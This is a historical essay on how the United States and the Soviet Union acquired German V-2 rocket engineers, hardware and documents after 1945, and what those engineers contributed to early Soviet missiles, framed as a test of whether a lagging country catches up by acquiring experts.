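# The Postwar Recruitment of German Rocket Engineers as a Model for Catching Up by Acquiring Experts

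## The V-2 in 1945 and what a rival could take from it

After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union and several smaller states took in engineers who had built the V-2 (engineering name A-4), a German ballistic missile first used in combat in September 1944. By early 1958 both large powers had satellites in orbit and were building intercontinental missiles. People who think a country that is behind in a technology catches up by acquiring experts, and that machines matter less, often cite this episode. How good an example it is depends on what the Germans had in 1945, how far behind the others were, and what can actually pass from one country to another in a technology transfer.

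### How the missile worked

The V-2 stood 14 metres tall, carried a one-tonne warhead and weighed about 12.5 tonnes at launch, nearly nine of them propellant. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, puts its range at 240 km; other accounts give figures up to 320 km. The engine ran for about a minute while the missile tilted onto its course, then the missile coasted like an artillery shell, reaching a peak altitude of 80 km or more. It came down faster than sound, so nobody on the ground heard it coming and no defence could stop it.

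The engine burned liquid oxygen with a fuel of three parts alcohol to one part water. Earlier designers had made combustion chambers long to give the propellants time to mix. Walter Thiel, whom the German team hired to design this engine, got better combustion from a short, nearly spherical chamber with higher pressure and better injectors (McCutcheon, *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, 2020). On its way to the injectors, the alcohol cooled the nozzle and chamber by flowing through their double wall. About 3 per cent of it seeped through small holes in the inner wall and formed a film of vapour between the metal and the flame. This cooling let the team weld the chamber from ordinary steel. The engine gave 25 tonnes of thrust.

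Feeding propellant into the combustion chamber was the harder job. The turbopump had to force in about 130 kg a second against a pressure of about 15 atmospheres, and it had to be light enough to fly. A 580-horsepower steam turbine drove two pumps, one for each propellant. The steam came from a reaction between concentrated hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate solution. Liquid oxygen at −183 °C flowed a short distance from steam at 385 °C, and the temperature difference tended to warp the assembly.

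Two gyroscopes, spinning wheels that hold their direction while the missile turns around them, sensed any departure from the set attitude. An early analogue computer converted their signals into commands for small motors, which moved four rudders on the fins and four graphite vanes in the exhaust. The vanes mattered most just after lift-off, when the missile was too slow for air to act on the fins. In most production missiles, an accelerometer tracked speed and shut down the engine at a preset velocity, which determined the range. Engineers developed the shape of the body and fins by testing models in a wind tunnel at up to two and a half times the speed of sound.

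The German Army had asked for a scatter of 2 or 3 miles at a range of 172 miles. In service, the V-2 was too inaccurate to use against anything smaller than a city. Harrison blames a badly designed tail for much of its instability in flight.

### The organisation behind it

Wernher von Braun, the programme's technical head, was a Berlin engineering student and amateur rocketeer when the Army arranged a secret doctorate for him in late 1932, as Smithsonian historian Michael Neufeld recounts in the National WWII Museum interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). Ten years later, after heavy Army spending, von Braun's group filled a research centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. It had its own test stands and wind tunnel, and a laboratory that only developed valves, because commercial ones were too heavy or could not handle the fluids.

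Much of the missile came from outside Peenemünde. According to McCutcheon, the pumps originated with Klein, Schanzlin & Becker, which made fire-fighting pumps, and the steam plant with Helmuth Walter's firm, which had devised something similar for torpedoes. A professor in Stuttgart worked out the nozzle angle, and Siemens supplied radio equipment. Besides design, Peenemünde's own contribution was getting all of these elements to work together.

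After air raids in August 1943, Hitler and the SS chief Heinrich Himmler moved V-2 assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen, to a factory called the Mittelwerk, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp did the work. The factory built most of the roughly 6,000 missiles. Up to 25,000 people died in the Dora camp system. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2 programme, about twice the number that the missile killed where it landed. The factory was as much a part of the engineers' programme as the wind tunnel was. Mick reports in *Serving Two Dictators* that Walter Dornberger, the officer responsible for the rocket programme, and Arthur Rudolph, a leading member of the team, had explicitly requested the prisoners.

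Harrison cites an estimate that the V-2 may have cost Germany 50 percent more than the atomic bomb cost the United States, which had a far larger economy.

### American and Soviet rocketry in 1945

The American group that came closest to this work was at the California Institute of Technology, and it had started with almost nothing. According to the memoir of its chief engineer (Malina, 1969), a senior Army ordnance officer advised the group that rockets had little future as missiles. When the group's director asked for $100,000 for 1939–40, an Air Corps major questioned whether the service should spend even $10,000 on rockets, and $10,000 turned out to be the limit. The group therefore built boosters to help heavy aircraft take off, and it avoided liquid oxygen, which the military considered too difficult to make, ship and store. Research on long-range missiles began only in 1944.

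The first notable result was the WAC Corporal, a research rocket a foot across and 16 feet long. In October 1945 it rose more than 40 miles, an American record according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Corporal* (2016). It had no guidance system, according to NASA's *75 Years Ago*, and the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams gives its thrust as 1,500 pounds. Sixteen months earlier, a V-2 fired straight up had reached about 109 miles (175 km).

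Soviet engineers had more of a tradition to draw on. They had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1933, and their Katyusha, a truck-mounted launcher for small solid-fuelled rockets, was the best rocket artillery of the war. But Stalin's purges badly damaged their work on larger liquid-fuelled engines. The secret police arrested Sergei Korolev, who was designing a rocket aircraft, and Valentin Glushko, his engine specialist, and both began the war as prisoners. By Harrison's estimate, even the biggest Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket had only about a fifteenth to a twentieth of the V-2's power.

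| Rocket | Country | First flown | Thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | Germany | 1942 | 25,000 kg |
| BI-1 rocket fighter | Soviet Union | 1942 | 1,100 kg |
| Caltech aircraft booster | United States | 1942 | 450 kg |
| WAC Corporal | United States | 1945 | 680 kg |

These ratios show the size of the gap, but they can't be converted into years. Part of the gap came from differences in what each country had tried to build. Harrison thinks it unlikely that Soviet designers would have pursued a long-range ballistic missile before the war, even without the purges. American designers had official advice against building one. Both countries had enough people who understood how a liquid-fuelled rocket works.

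### Hardware, documents, people and a working organisation

A rival that wanted the V-2 could take the missiles and their parts, the drawings and reports, or the engineers. In principle it could also take a working organisation, meaning a team with its suppliers, test stands and routines still in place. Each of the four would give the rival something different.

Both propellants entered the combustion chamber through the injector head, the dome at the top of the chamber. The head held eighteen steel cups. Each cup had a brass nozzle in the middle, with 120 drilled holes for the oxygen. By McCutcheon's count, 68 small alcohol injectors surrounded each nozzle. Alexander Savochkin, who teaches computer-aided design in Moscow and models V-2 parts as a hobby, puts the whole head at about 1,100 parts.

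An engineer can learn a lot from a captured head by measuring every hole and analysing the brass. In the summer of 1944, Soviet and British searchers collected V-2 wreckage, including a combustion chamber, around a German test range in Poland. Anatoly Zak recounts on his history site RussianSpaceWeb that engineers at a Moscow institute used those pieces to calculate the thrust correctly at around 25 tonnes. They began reconstructing the overall design on paper and, according to one of them, had proposed a version with a range of 600 km by November.

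But a rival could not tell from examining the engine why it had eighteen cups. Thiel had a cup that worked in a small engine, and grouping eighteen of them kept combustion stable in the big one. The team hoped to replace them with one large injector but could not perfect it before production began, so anyone copying the head would have reproduced a stopgap with 1,100 parts.

The German drawings were detailed enough that a factory could order parts from them. Savochkin built his model entirely from German drawings of 1940 to 1945, and it shows each type of brass insert in its proper ring. But a drawing gives the tolerance on a hole and seldom records what happened to the engine when someone exceeded it. The papers were also incomplete. In mid-1944, when the missile was already in production, the programme still had no full parts list.

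An engineer who had worked on the head would know about the failed single injector and which variants had burned through. He would also know how to work around liquid oxygen, where one fingerprint on a surface under pressure could cause an explosion. But he could not make 1,100 parts, and he might know little about pumps, so a rival would also need the organisation. No two turbopumps came out quite alike, so the Germans fitted rings to the pump outlets to correct the mixture on each one. This required people and equipment to measure each pump, and a factory that could wait for the results.

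Know-how is the practical ability to make a technology work, including whatever the drawings leave out. Some of it, such as the rule about fingerprints, could easily be written down, but nobody has done so. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and instead pass on by working together, such as a feel for which irregularities in a test firing are harmless. According to Harrison, the German know-how that was hardest to transfer belonged to the team as a whole, which would mean that a rival could hire every member and still lose some of it.

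The historian Douglas O'Reagan studied the Allied hunt for German technology, which ranged from rockets to watches and forestry. He concludes that although the Allies controlled occupied Germany completely, they repeatedly found that reports were not enough and that they had to work with Germans for a sustained period. He cites the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in a 1948 interview that the best way to send information is to "wrap it up in a person." Yet Cassidy (2019), in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's book, lists failures for every method of transfer. Many American microfilms went unread because they had no index, many of the factory buildings that the Soviets shipped home stayed in pieces because there were no blueprints, and many of the scientists had too little to do.

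Harrison reverses Oppenheimer's order. He argues that the Soviet Union gained most from simply knowing that a big long-range missile was possible. Hardware and documents came next, and the German engineers came last, because the country already had its own rocket engineers but had lacked the idea. I think the two historians disagree less than this suggests.

The value of a carrier of knowledge depends on what the recipient lacks. O'Reagan describes fields in which the recipient lacked practice, while Harrison describes one in which it lacked a concept.

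What a rival could take from the V-2 also depended on its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use outside knowledge, given its own engineers, factories, money and organisation. Harrison quotes the economic historian David Landes: "good innovators make good imitators." The Moscow group of 1944 had the engineering ability but lacked organisational support. The aviation ministry doubted that the missile had much potential or was the ministry's business, and broke the group up.

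### Counting the years saved

The natural measure of a transfer is years saved, meaning how much earlier a country reached a capability than it would have without the transfer. Archives show when the country reached it, but the date it would have done so otherwise is counterfactual and has to be estimated. Suppose a country flies its copy of a missile in 1948. The launch looks the same whether its own engineers would have managed it in 1950, in which case the transfer saved two years, or in 1956, in which case it saved eight.

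Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade, though he added that both superpowers had rocket groups before any Germans arrived. His estimate compares the real world with one that had no V-2. Estimating the engineers' contribution requires comparing the real world with one in which the latecomer got the wreckage, the drawings and the news that such a missile works, but without the engineers. The time saved by recruiting them can hardly be more than Neufeld's estimate and may be much less.

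Later success is also a poor measure of what the Germans contributed, because missile budgets grew too. The V-2 was not worth its cost with a conventional warhead, but the atomic bomb changed that calculation. Governments that had balked at $10,000 now had a reason to spend heavily on missiles, and the money would have sped up their own engineers' work as well.

Does the case support a general rule that a latecomer catches up by acquiring experts, and if so, on what conditions? The same rule might apply to AI systems, which are computer programs that learn from data to do work that otherwise takes human skill. Their holders can copy them, which von Braun's employers could not do with him. The rule might also apply to a replicator industry, one whose machines can build most or all of the machines needed to enlarge it. Whether it would hold in either setting depends first on how much the rocket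 engineers contributed.

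## Who took the experts, the parts and the papers, 1945 to 1947

American troops reached most of the V-2 programme first. In April 1945 the First Army took Nordhausen, the site of the Mittelwerk factory, and on 2 May von Braun and several colleagues surrendered to American soldiers in Austria. But the Allies had assigned the Nordhausen region to the Soviet occupation zone, so the Americans had only until the end of June to remove what they wanted. They took most of the leading designers and a great deal of hardware and documents. The Soviets got the factory region, with its workshops and skilled workers, but few of the senior engineers.

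### Parts, papers and a list of names

The American search for rocket hardware began with a 1944 plan called Special Mission V-2, according to *Covert Legions* (Boghardt, 2022), an official history of US Army intelligence in occupied Germany. The Army's Ordnance Department, which was responsible for weapons, wanted the components of one hundred missiles, and the capture of the factory made them available. In *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* (Library of Social Science), the historian Brian Crim also mentions freighters full of equipment and caches of documents that the Americans recovered from caves and abandoned warehouses.

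By the end of the war, search teams had seized several hundred tons of documents from all branches of German technology and shipped 700,000 pounds of equipment to the United States. Boghardt cites an expert of the time who thought this material would advance American research by several years. That forecast was about the documents and equipment alone, without the engineers, and it was made before anyone had tried to build much from the material.

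The most useful paper may have been a list of people. An American team captured Werner Osenberg, a German Research Council official, near Göttingen. He had information on virtually every important scientist in the country, and Major Robert Staver of the Ordnance Department used it to make a list of people to find. One interrogator recalled learning more about the German war effort from a few days of conversation with leading figures than from all the digging for drawings and models. He meant an overview of what the Germans had been doing, though, not how to build a missile.

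### Overcast and Paperclip

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set up the first recruitment programme, Overcast, on 20 July 1945, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* recounts. It allowed up to 350 specialists to come to America on short-term visas, officially to help defeat Japan, which surrendered the next month. Staver wanted 350 people for rockets alone.

The contracts offered no lasting career, and recruits had to leave their families in a housing project at Landshut in Bavaria. Fewer than 200 people signed up. The rocket engineers were the keenest, and 127 of them accepted when Colonel Holger Toftoy of the Ordnance Department offered them one-year contracts in August. The Army flew von Braun and the first few others to Delaware in September, without the normal visa applications or denazification procedures.

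In March 1946 the War Department absorbed Overcast into a larger programme, Paperclip, named after the clips that officers put on the folders of people they wanted. Paperclip could take up to 1,000 Germans and Austrians, who received long-term contracts and could bring their families. Dean Acheson of the State Department sent the policy to President Truman on 30 August, who approved it on 3 September. By early 1948, Boghardt reports, 475 specialists had arrived, and most stayed for good.

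Better terms clearly helped recruitment, but so did conditions in Germany. Recruitment fell off in the 1950s, when specialists could find good jobs at home. The Americans had been hiring from a defeated country whose weapons industry had just shut down. A latecomer that wants a rival's engineers can't normally expect those conditions.

### Rebuilding the missile in Thuringia

The US Army left Bleicherode, a small town near Nordhausen, on 30 June 1945, and Soviet forces arrived a day later. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, two Soviet engineers, Boris Chertok and Aleksey Isaev, settled in the mansion that von Braun had recently occupied. They started the Institute Rabe with twelve Germans, taking the name from an abbreviation of the German for rocket construction and development. Its first job was to recreate the missile's control system.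 Engine firings resumed by 6 September at Lehesten, the Germans' test site to the south.

The Rabe institute badly needed someone who had worked near the top of the German rocket programme. In August Chertok recruited Helmut Gröttrup from the American zone. Gröttrup had been deputy head of guidance and electrical systems at Peenemünde. He brought his family and got his own office. He would vouch for only two of the German specialists already at the institute, because he didn't know the rest.

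Many party and state officials in Moscow wanted all Soviet specialists home by February 1946. According to *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of Chertok's memoirs, General Lev Gaydukov and the armaments chief Dmitry Ustinov persuaded the leadership to expand the work instead. Gaydukov became director of a new Institute Nordhausen, with Korolev as his first deputy. The institute took in Rabe as its control-systems branch. One factory made engines and turbopumps, and another assembled missiles from what remained at the Mittelwerk. A bureau in Sömmerda restored the drawings with the help of a large set of design documents found in Prague. A group of ballistics and aerodynamics experts did its calculations in an empty savings bank.

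By the summer of 1946 about 6,000 Germans worked for the institute, or over 7,000 including its subcontractors. Food was part of the attraction, because most Germans were hungry. A German engineer with a degree received sixty eggs, five pounds of butter and twelve pounds of meat every fortnight.

The instruments gave the most trouble. Siemens had made the gyroscopes, but its factories were out of reach, so the institute ordered twenty sets from the optical firm Zeiss in Jena, which delivered them in about six months. Two of the German specialists warned that they would be less precise than the Siemens ones. The Soviet engineers didn't worry much about this, but learned in later flight tests that the Germans had been right. Some electronic parts came from the ruins of the Mittelwerk, and Germans crossed into the Western zones to get others.

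By October the institute had finished twelve missiles and had parts ready for ten more. In ground tests each of the twelve showed at least ten faults, typically missing electrical contacts or short circuits. German firms were building two special trains so that crews could fire missiles from empty steppe, each with at least twenty cars carrying laboratories, workshops, sleeping compartments and launch equipment.

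Soviet engineers used the institute as a school. Ustinov told them they would reproduce the German missile exactly before they tried anything of their own, although many had already found faults in it and wanted to design a better one. Georgiy Stepan, a young engineer, arrived knowing nothing about the electrohydraulic devices that moved the missile's control surfaces and left able to work on them independently. Officers of a new missile brigade also trained in the laboratories.

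Chertok thinks the Soviet Union could not have provided such working conditions at home in the first two years after the war. He also quotes Korolev's opinion that the most valuable result was a "solid creative team of like-minded individuals", meaning the Soviet engineers. Both men had a national reputation to protect, but the institute's staffing supports them, since Moscow kept sending new graduates to Thuringia who would later run parts of the Soviet programme.

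### The removals of October 1946

On 13 May 1946 the Soviet leadership issued a decree creating a missile industry, with its own test range and special troops. NII-88, a new institute near Moscow, would be the leading research centre. The decree also called for moving the German work and some 2,000 German specialists in various fields to the Soviet Union by the end of the year. Chertok describes the decree as a reaction to his colleagues' work in Germany and partly to American work on the same missile.

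The Soviets had several reasons to move the work out of Germany. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* cites a letter of 7 May in which an artillery officer complained that too many Germans had direct access to Soviet plans for later missiles. Western intelligence could easily learn about the project. The institute was also restoring German military industry, which the Allies had agreed to dismantle, so the other powers might have demanded inspections.

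Ivan Serov, a senior secret police officer, organised the removals. Early in October he asked the institute's Soviet managers for lists of useful Germans, whom he would take whether or not they wished to go. He also asked for a farewell banquet with plenty of alcohol, which he forbade the Soviet hosts to drink. The managers entertained about 200 guests at a restaurant, supposedly to celebrate the first dozen missiles. At about four the next morning, trucks pulled up at the Germans' homes. An officer, an interpreter and soldiers told each family that it was leaving for the Soviet Union.

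Wives could stay behind unless their husbands insisted. Gröttrup's wife refused to go without her two cows, so the army found a goods wagon and hay for them. Chertok thought the only real volunteer on the train might have been the archivist, who was not on the list but demanded a place because her husband was a prisoner of war in Russia.

Historians call this the Osoaviakhim operation, after a Soviet volunteer society for aviation and chemical defence. It took place across the Soviet zone and is usually dated to 22 October, though Chertok puts it a night later. About 2,500 police officers took part. The list Serov received beforehand named about 2,200 specialists, more than half of them in aviation.

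The Western representatives in Berlin protested that the removals violated human rights. Gröttrup wrote his own protest on the train. According to RussianSpaceWeb, officials returned it to him in December, told him that the Soviet Union had a legal right to deport Germans for reconstruction, and warned that he could end up in the Urals if he didn't cooperate.

### Taking experts so that a rival could not have them

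The Americans had moved people by force too, sixteen months earlier. Before handing over Thuringia and Saxony, British forces took about 250 scientists west and the Americans took about ten times as many. Many were glad to leave, but Boghardt notes that the Army had to compel others. The Army had no laboratories for most of them and settled many in villages where they had nothing to do.

*Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann 2023) uses the officials' terms for the two motives, "exploitation" for putting a specialist to work and "denial" for keeping him from another country, usually the Soviet Union but sometimes France. The Americans repeatedly caught French recruiters in the American zone. Paperclip made denial an official reason for selecting someone. In 1949 the agency that ran the programme suggested physically restraining key scientists who tried to leave the Western zones. A secret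 American list from the same year named Austrians whose return to their country "should be forestalled at all costs", including the physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Lise Meitner. O'Reagan sums up the American attitude as a willingness to hire anyone who might benefit others.

Hiring engineers to deny them to the Soviets makes headcounts hard to interpret. An engineer whom the Army hired only for that reason counts toward the American total but may have saved the United States no time. If denial worked, it slowed the Soviet programme, and that doesn't show up in any American achievement.

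The US Army moved 400 scientists and their families from Jena to the town of Heidenheim. In 1947 Heidenheim's mayor, the nuclear physicist Werner Kliefoth, wrote that Germany could rebuild its dismantled factories but could not replace the scientific talent it had lost. The same reasoning favors acquiring experts over machines.

### Early doubts about the rocket team

In June 1945 Allied headquarters sent a small counterintelligence team to screen von Braun's group, which the Army was holding near Garmisch in Bavaria. One member was Second Lieutenant Walter Jessel, a German Jew from Frankfurt who had emigrated in 1933. He had to separate the useful technical staff from Nazi hangers-on.

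Jessel sorted the detainees into early rocket enthusiasts, Army personnel who had joined in 1941, and a larger group of technicians from industry and the engineering schools, whom he trusted least. He found von Braun deceptive and opportunistic, and advised against taking him to America. In his diary he called the team "all unrepentant Nazis aware of their bargaining power with the Americans." He was more careful in his official report, writing that there were not very many fanatics and that these people were driven by the wish to continue their work for whoever would pay. Almost all expected a war between the United States and Russia. They were impatient for the Americans to see their value, and some toyed with going over to the Soviets if it took too long.

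According to Library of Social Science, the interrogators also noticed that few of the engineers felt confident that they could make their own way in Germany or anywhere else. They relied on von Braun and Dornberger, which gave the two men great power over the group and over anyone who wanted to employ it. This reliance fits Harrison's point that much of the German know-how belonged to the team as a whole. It also meant that the Army would struggle to hire the engineers without their leaders.

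Henry Robertson, chief scientific adviser to the American agency that collected German technology, thought Dornberger "not a first-rate technician" and very dangerous, and recommended cutting him off from his former subordinates. Another official suggested trading him to the Russians for a dish of caviar. Jessel disliked him as much as anyone did, but had never met anyone better at explaining engineering to a layman. Dornberger eventually joined an American company.

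The objections were mainly about the engineers' character and did not show that they would be useless. About a week before Jessel's interviews, Major General Hugh Knerr of the Army Air Forces had written that the United States was alarmingly backward in many fields and would stay several years behind unless it seized both the equipment and the brains that had developed it, and put the combination back to work. He did not think either would be enough alone. Knerr was arguing for a policy, and his "several years" is no more reliable as a measurement than the expert's forecast about captured documents.

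### Nazi records and forced labour

Many Paperclip recruits had never belonged to the Nazi Party or its paramilitary organisations, the SA and the SS, but several members of the rocket team faced questions about more serious matters than party membership. American agents described Arthur Rudolph, who had helped bring prisoners to the Mittelwerk, as "100% Nazi" and proposed interning him. They also heard that Georg Rickhey, another manager there, had instigated the hanging of twelve foreign labourers. Both men went to America. After public pressure, the Army returned Rickhey to Germany, where a court acquitted him in 1947 for lack of evidence.

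Boghardt reports that the military government had classed Rudolph as "an ardent Nazi" and that the agency running Paperclip inserted the word "not" into his record. When the State Department resisted some visas, one of the agency's officers complained that it was "beating a dead Nazi horse." Screening did stop some people. An Austrian expert on shale oil stayed in Europe because he had been an SS captain, but he also had no famous team waiting for him and no general pressing his case.

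When the War Department made Paperclip public in November 1946, Albert Einstein and 39 others wrote to Truman expressing concern. The secretary of war answered a similar complaint by pointing out that the Russians had also taken a great many German scientists. The dispute resumed in the 1980s. Rudolph left the United States in 1984, after the Justice Department confronted him with evidence that he had used slave labour. The journalists Linda Hunt and Tom Bower then used declassified files to argue that officers had broken the law and violated the president's orders by bringing in people with serious Nazi records.

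The historian John Gimbel replied in the *International History Review* in 1990, rejecting the claim that the officers had conspired against Truman's policy. The disagreement comes partly from the rules. A Paperclip directive excluded people "with Nazi or militaristic records", and officials would have kept out much of the rocket team if they had applied it literally. In practice, as Hagmann notes, party membership did not disqualify a candidate. Gimbel's reply weakens the charge of conspiracy but does not account for the edited file on Rudolph.

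Neufeld gives Hunt credit for her research but thinks the books in this tradition are unbalanced. Reviewing Annie Jacobsen's 2014 book *Operation Paperclip* in The Space Review, he complains that it concentrates on scandals, hardly mentions what the recruits achieved, and is full of errors. He thinks the only balanced general history dates from 1971, before the most important files became public.

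### Two unequal shares

The figures below do not all count the same thing. Some are plans, and the totals for all fields cover different periods.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in all fields | 475 by early 1948; 642 by end of 1952; about 1,500 by 1962 | about 2,200 listed for removal in October 1946 |
| Rocket specialists | 127 who accepted the first contracts | 177 removed |
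| Family members | left behind under Overcast, admitted under Paperclip | roughly 4,000 expected, all fields |
| V-2 missiles or parts | components for 100 (planned) | 12 missiles, parts for 10 more |
| Documents | several hundred tons, all fields, seized with the British | restored V-2 drawings, in multiple sets |

The three American totals come from Boghardt, Hagmann and Library of Social Science, in that order. The Soviet figures for people come from RussianSpaceWeb, and those for missiles come from Chertok.

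The number of German rocket specialists in the Soviet Union depends heavily on who is counted. NII-88 had 136 of the Germans who were removed, or 495 people including their families. Of the 136, 73 went straight to a separate branch on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger north-west of Moscow, so only about 60 started at the main site. Another 23 went to Glushko's engine bureau, and a third group went to a bureau for flight controls. The list drawn up before the operation had named 500 rocket specialists for the armaments ministry. That ministry also took optical experts from Jena, which may explain some of the gap between the 500 listed and the smaller number who went to the rocket organisations.

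One country got the senior designers and the other did not, and both went on to build missiles. A natural experiment would require the two countries to be otherwise similar, but they also differed in money, factories and how many rocket engineers they already had. Nor were the engineers distributed at random, since those with the most to offer could choose, and most of them chose the Americans. One of them later said that they had despised the French, feared the Russians and doubted that the British could pay.

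The two shares were also connected. Gröttrup and some of the instruments reached the Soviets from the Western zones, and each government expanded its programme partly because of what the other was doing.

The table also leaves out the 6,000 or more Germans who worked on the missile alongside Soviet engineers in Thuringia for up to fifteen months. Most of them never went to the Soviet Union. If the Soviet programme then did well with few senior Germans, it could be because experts mattered little, or because its engineers had already learned what they needed in Thuringia.

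## What the Germans did for Soviet missiles, 1946 to 1957

In 1951 Lavrenty Beria, who supervised the Soviet atomic programme, asked the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, what the German rocket specialists had been doing since their removal from Germany five years earlier. Ustinov answered on 15 October in a top-secret report, the *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (1951), which lists their work year by year. He knew what Soviet engineers were building and what the Germans were designing, and few later writers on the subject had seen both.

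### Restoring and firing the V-2

The Germans reached NII-88, the new missile institute at Podlipki near Moscow, in November 1946. It occupied a half-abandoned artillery plant whose condition shocked even the Soviet engineers, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Equipment from Thuringia lay in the snow beside the railway, turning into scrap. The design offices lacked tools and even tables. Many documents and blueprints had disappeared on the way or been taken by competing ministries.

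The ministry still paid the Germans well. From May 1947 Helmut Gröttrup, who led them, earned 8,500 roubles a month, while Korolev, the Soviet chief designer, earned 6,000. A German engineer with a diploma got 4,000, about four times the pay of an average Russian engineer. Gröttrup had gone on strike in April, partly because he could not find out what the rest of the institute was doing. He returned to full-time work in July.

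In 1947 the Germans worked mostly on the V-2. Ustinov reports that they helped complete its documentation, did aerodynamic and ballistic calculations, and advised Soviet engineers. They tested components and set up machinery from Germany, including special welding machines for tail sections. They also helped assemble ten missiles from German parts.

In October and November a joint team fired eleven V-2s at Kapustin Yar, a new test range in the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. Five reached the target, about the same success rate as in the war, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopaedia article *R-1 (missile)*. Ustinov credits the Germans with considerable help at the range, and Chertok's memoirs give an example. When one of the early missiles veered far off course, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch worked out that vibration was drowning out the signal from a gyroscope, a problem that a drawing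 of the circuit would not have shown. They suggested an electrical filter, which worked.

Magnus had never worked at Peenemünde. Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island* recounts that Gröttrup recruited him and several other scientists in Germany after the war, and told his wife in 1949 that their lack of Peenemünde habits was an advantage. So the Soviet Union acquired, in part, general ability in fields such as gyroscopes and control, from people who had come to the V-2 about as late as the Soviet engineers had.

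### Making the missile from Soviet parts

The Soviet Union could assemble German parts but still lacked an industry that could make them. The decree of May 1946 had ordered a copy of the V-2 in domestic materials, and Korolev's engineers called it the R-1.

The engineers had a great deal of trouble with materials. By Chertok's count, the V-2 contained 86 grades of steel, of which Soviet industry could match 32 in 1947. Of 87 types of rubber, seal, insulation and plastic, it could supply 48. For each missing material, the engineers had to choose a substitute, then check whether a part made from it still fitted, sealed and survived a firing. Harrison cites the historian Ulrich Albrecht, who found that adapting foreign technology to Soviet conditions usually took a major research effort and that copying without adaptation usually failed. Albrecht therefore prefers the term "add-on engineering"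 to "reverse engineering".

Manufacturers also need to know which parts to reject. The US National Security Agency's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* describes acceptance specifications, manufacturing procedures and studies of how to use test instruments in production, all written by the Germans while they were still at Bleicherode. Such papers contain much of what a new supplier needs to make parts within tolerance, and Soviet engineers could take them home.

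The engines went to Glushko's bureau at Khimki, on the edge of Moscow. Several of the Germans there worked in production. One ran liquid oxygen production, and others were deputy heads of workshops and of the test stand. The fullest account of this work is a history of the "German trace" in Soviet rocketry by Vyacheslav Rakhmanin, a chief specialist at the company that grew out of Glushko's bureau (Rakhmanin, *О "немецком следе" в истории отечественного ракетостроения*). In his account, the German production engineers had already been more useful than the designers in Thuringia. They knew the manufacturing steps, could explain what captured tools were for, and repaired damaged equipment alongside the workmen.

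Glushko thought little of the Germans he had met, complaining that none of them had played a notable part in developing the engine and that they could not work independently. His two proposals for a Soviet engine plant did not mention using Germans. His test crews watched the Germans run only three or four firings at Lehesten before running the next one without help.

Yet the captured papers lacked the methods for calculating heat transfer, propellant mixing and gas flow through the nozzle, as well as the experimental coefficients that made the textbook formulas fit a real engine. The people at Peenemünde who knew these things best had gone to America or, like Thiel, died in the war, so Glushko's engineers had to work them out again. The most powerful combustion chamber they had built before gave 0.6 tonnes of thrust, about a fortieth of the V-2's.

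The Soviet engineers did not think everything in the German engine was better than their own work. Rakhmanin lists Soviet designs from before or during the war that he considers more advanced: a ribbed chamber wall that cooled better than the V-2's smooth one, injectors that swirled the propellant, and chemical ignition in place of a powder charge. The bureau had solved a number of small problems but had never had to solve them in an engine as large as the V-2's.

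Flight tests of the R-1 began on 13 September 1948, about two years after the removals, and revealed a variety of unexpected faults. The missile entered service in 1950 and eventually became considerably more reliable than the V-2. Although Soviet factories had a finished design to work from, they took about as long to get the R-1 from its first tests into service as the Germans had taken to get the V-2 from its first successful flight, in October 1942, to combat use two years later.

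Chertok later called the V-2 and R-1 the "first breakthrough into a completely new field of technology", as quoted by the Russian news agency Sputnik in *Unique PHOTOS Detailing Creation of USSR's First Ballistic Missile Released* (2018). The project gave the Soviet Union suppliers and materials it had lacked, which Soviet engineers then used for their own missiles. The Germans contributed, but they could not have developed these suppliers and materials from a design office, which was nearly all they had from 1948.

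### Four missiles on paper

Besides restoring the V-2, the Germans had orders to design its successors. Ustinov lists four projects.

| German project | Year | Range | Payload | Stage Ustinov reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-10 (G-1) | 1948 | 800 km | 250 kg | preliminary design |
| R-12 | 1948 | 2,500 km | 1 tonne | initial concept |
| R-14 (G-4) | 1949 | 3,000 km | 3 tonnes | preliminary design |
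| R-15, a winged missile | 1949 | 3,000 km | 3 tonnes | initial concept |

The R-12 that Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962 and the R-14 of 1960 were different missiles from the German projects with the same numbers. Both came from Mikhail Yangel's bureau in Ukraine and burned different propellants from the German projects.

The R-10 began in mid-1947 as a thorough revision of the V-2. The V-2's tanks sat inside an outer shell that carried the loads of flight, whereas the walls of both R-10 tanks would carry those loads themselves, saving the weight of the shell. On 25 September 1947 Gröttrup presented the design to sixty scientists, officers and officials at NII-88. Vasily Mishin, Korolev's deputy, reviewed it favourably but pointed out that the R-2, which Korolev's team was designing for the same purpose, would be easier to build with what Soviet factories could then produce. The council approved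 the German design and asked for more detail.

The same thing happened at a meeting on 28 December 1948. Yuri Pobedonostsev, a leading Soviet engineer, thought the Germans deserved "praise and honor" for making working parts of the missile with very little equipment. But Gröttrup learned that the R-2 had official approval and a detachable warhead, which the Germans had earlier proposed for the R-10. He told the meeting that more design work on the R-10 would be pointless unless somebody built and tested it.

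Ustinov visited the Germans in April 1949 and asked for a missile that could carry three tonnes for 3,000 km. He did not tell them that Korolev had the same requirement for a missile called the R-3. The Germans considered about ten arrangements and chose a single-stage rocket in the shape of a slim cone, with an engine of 100 tonnes' thrust. It would weigh 71 to 73 tonnes with fuel and 7 tonnes without, including the three-tonne warhead. That left four tonnes for the tanks, engine and controls of a rocket carrying about 65 tonnes of propellant, or about 16 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of structure, compared with less than four in the V-2.

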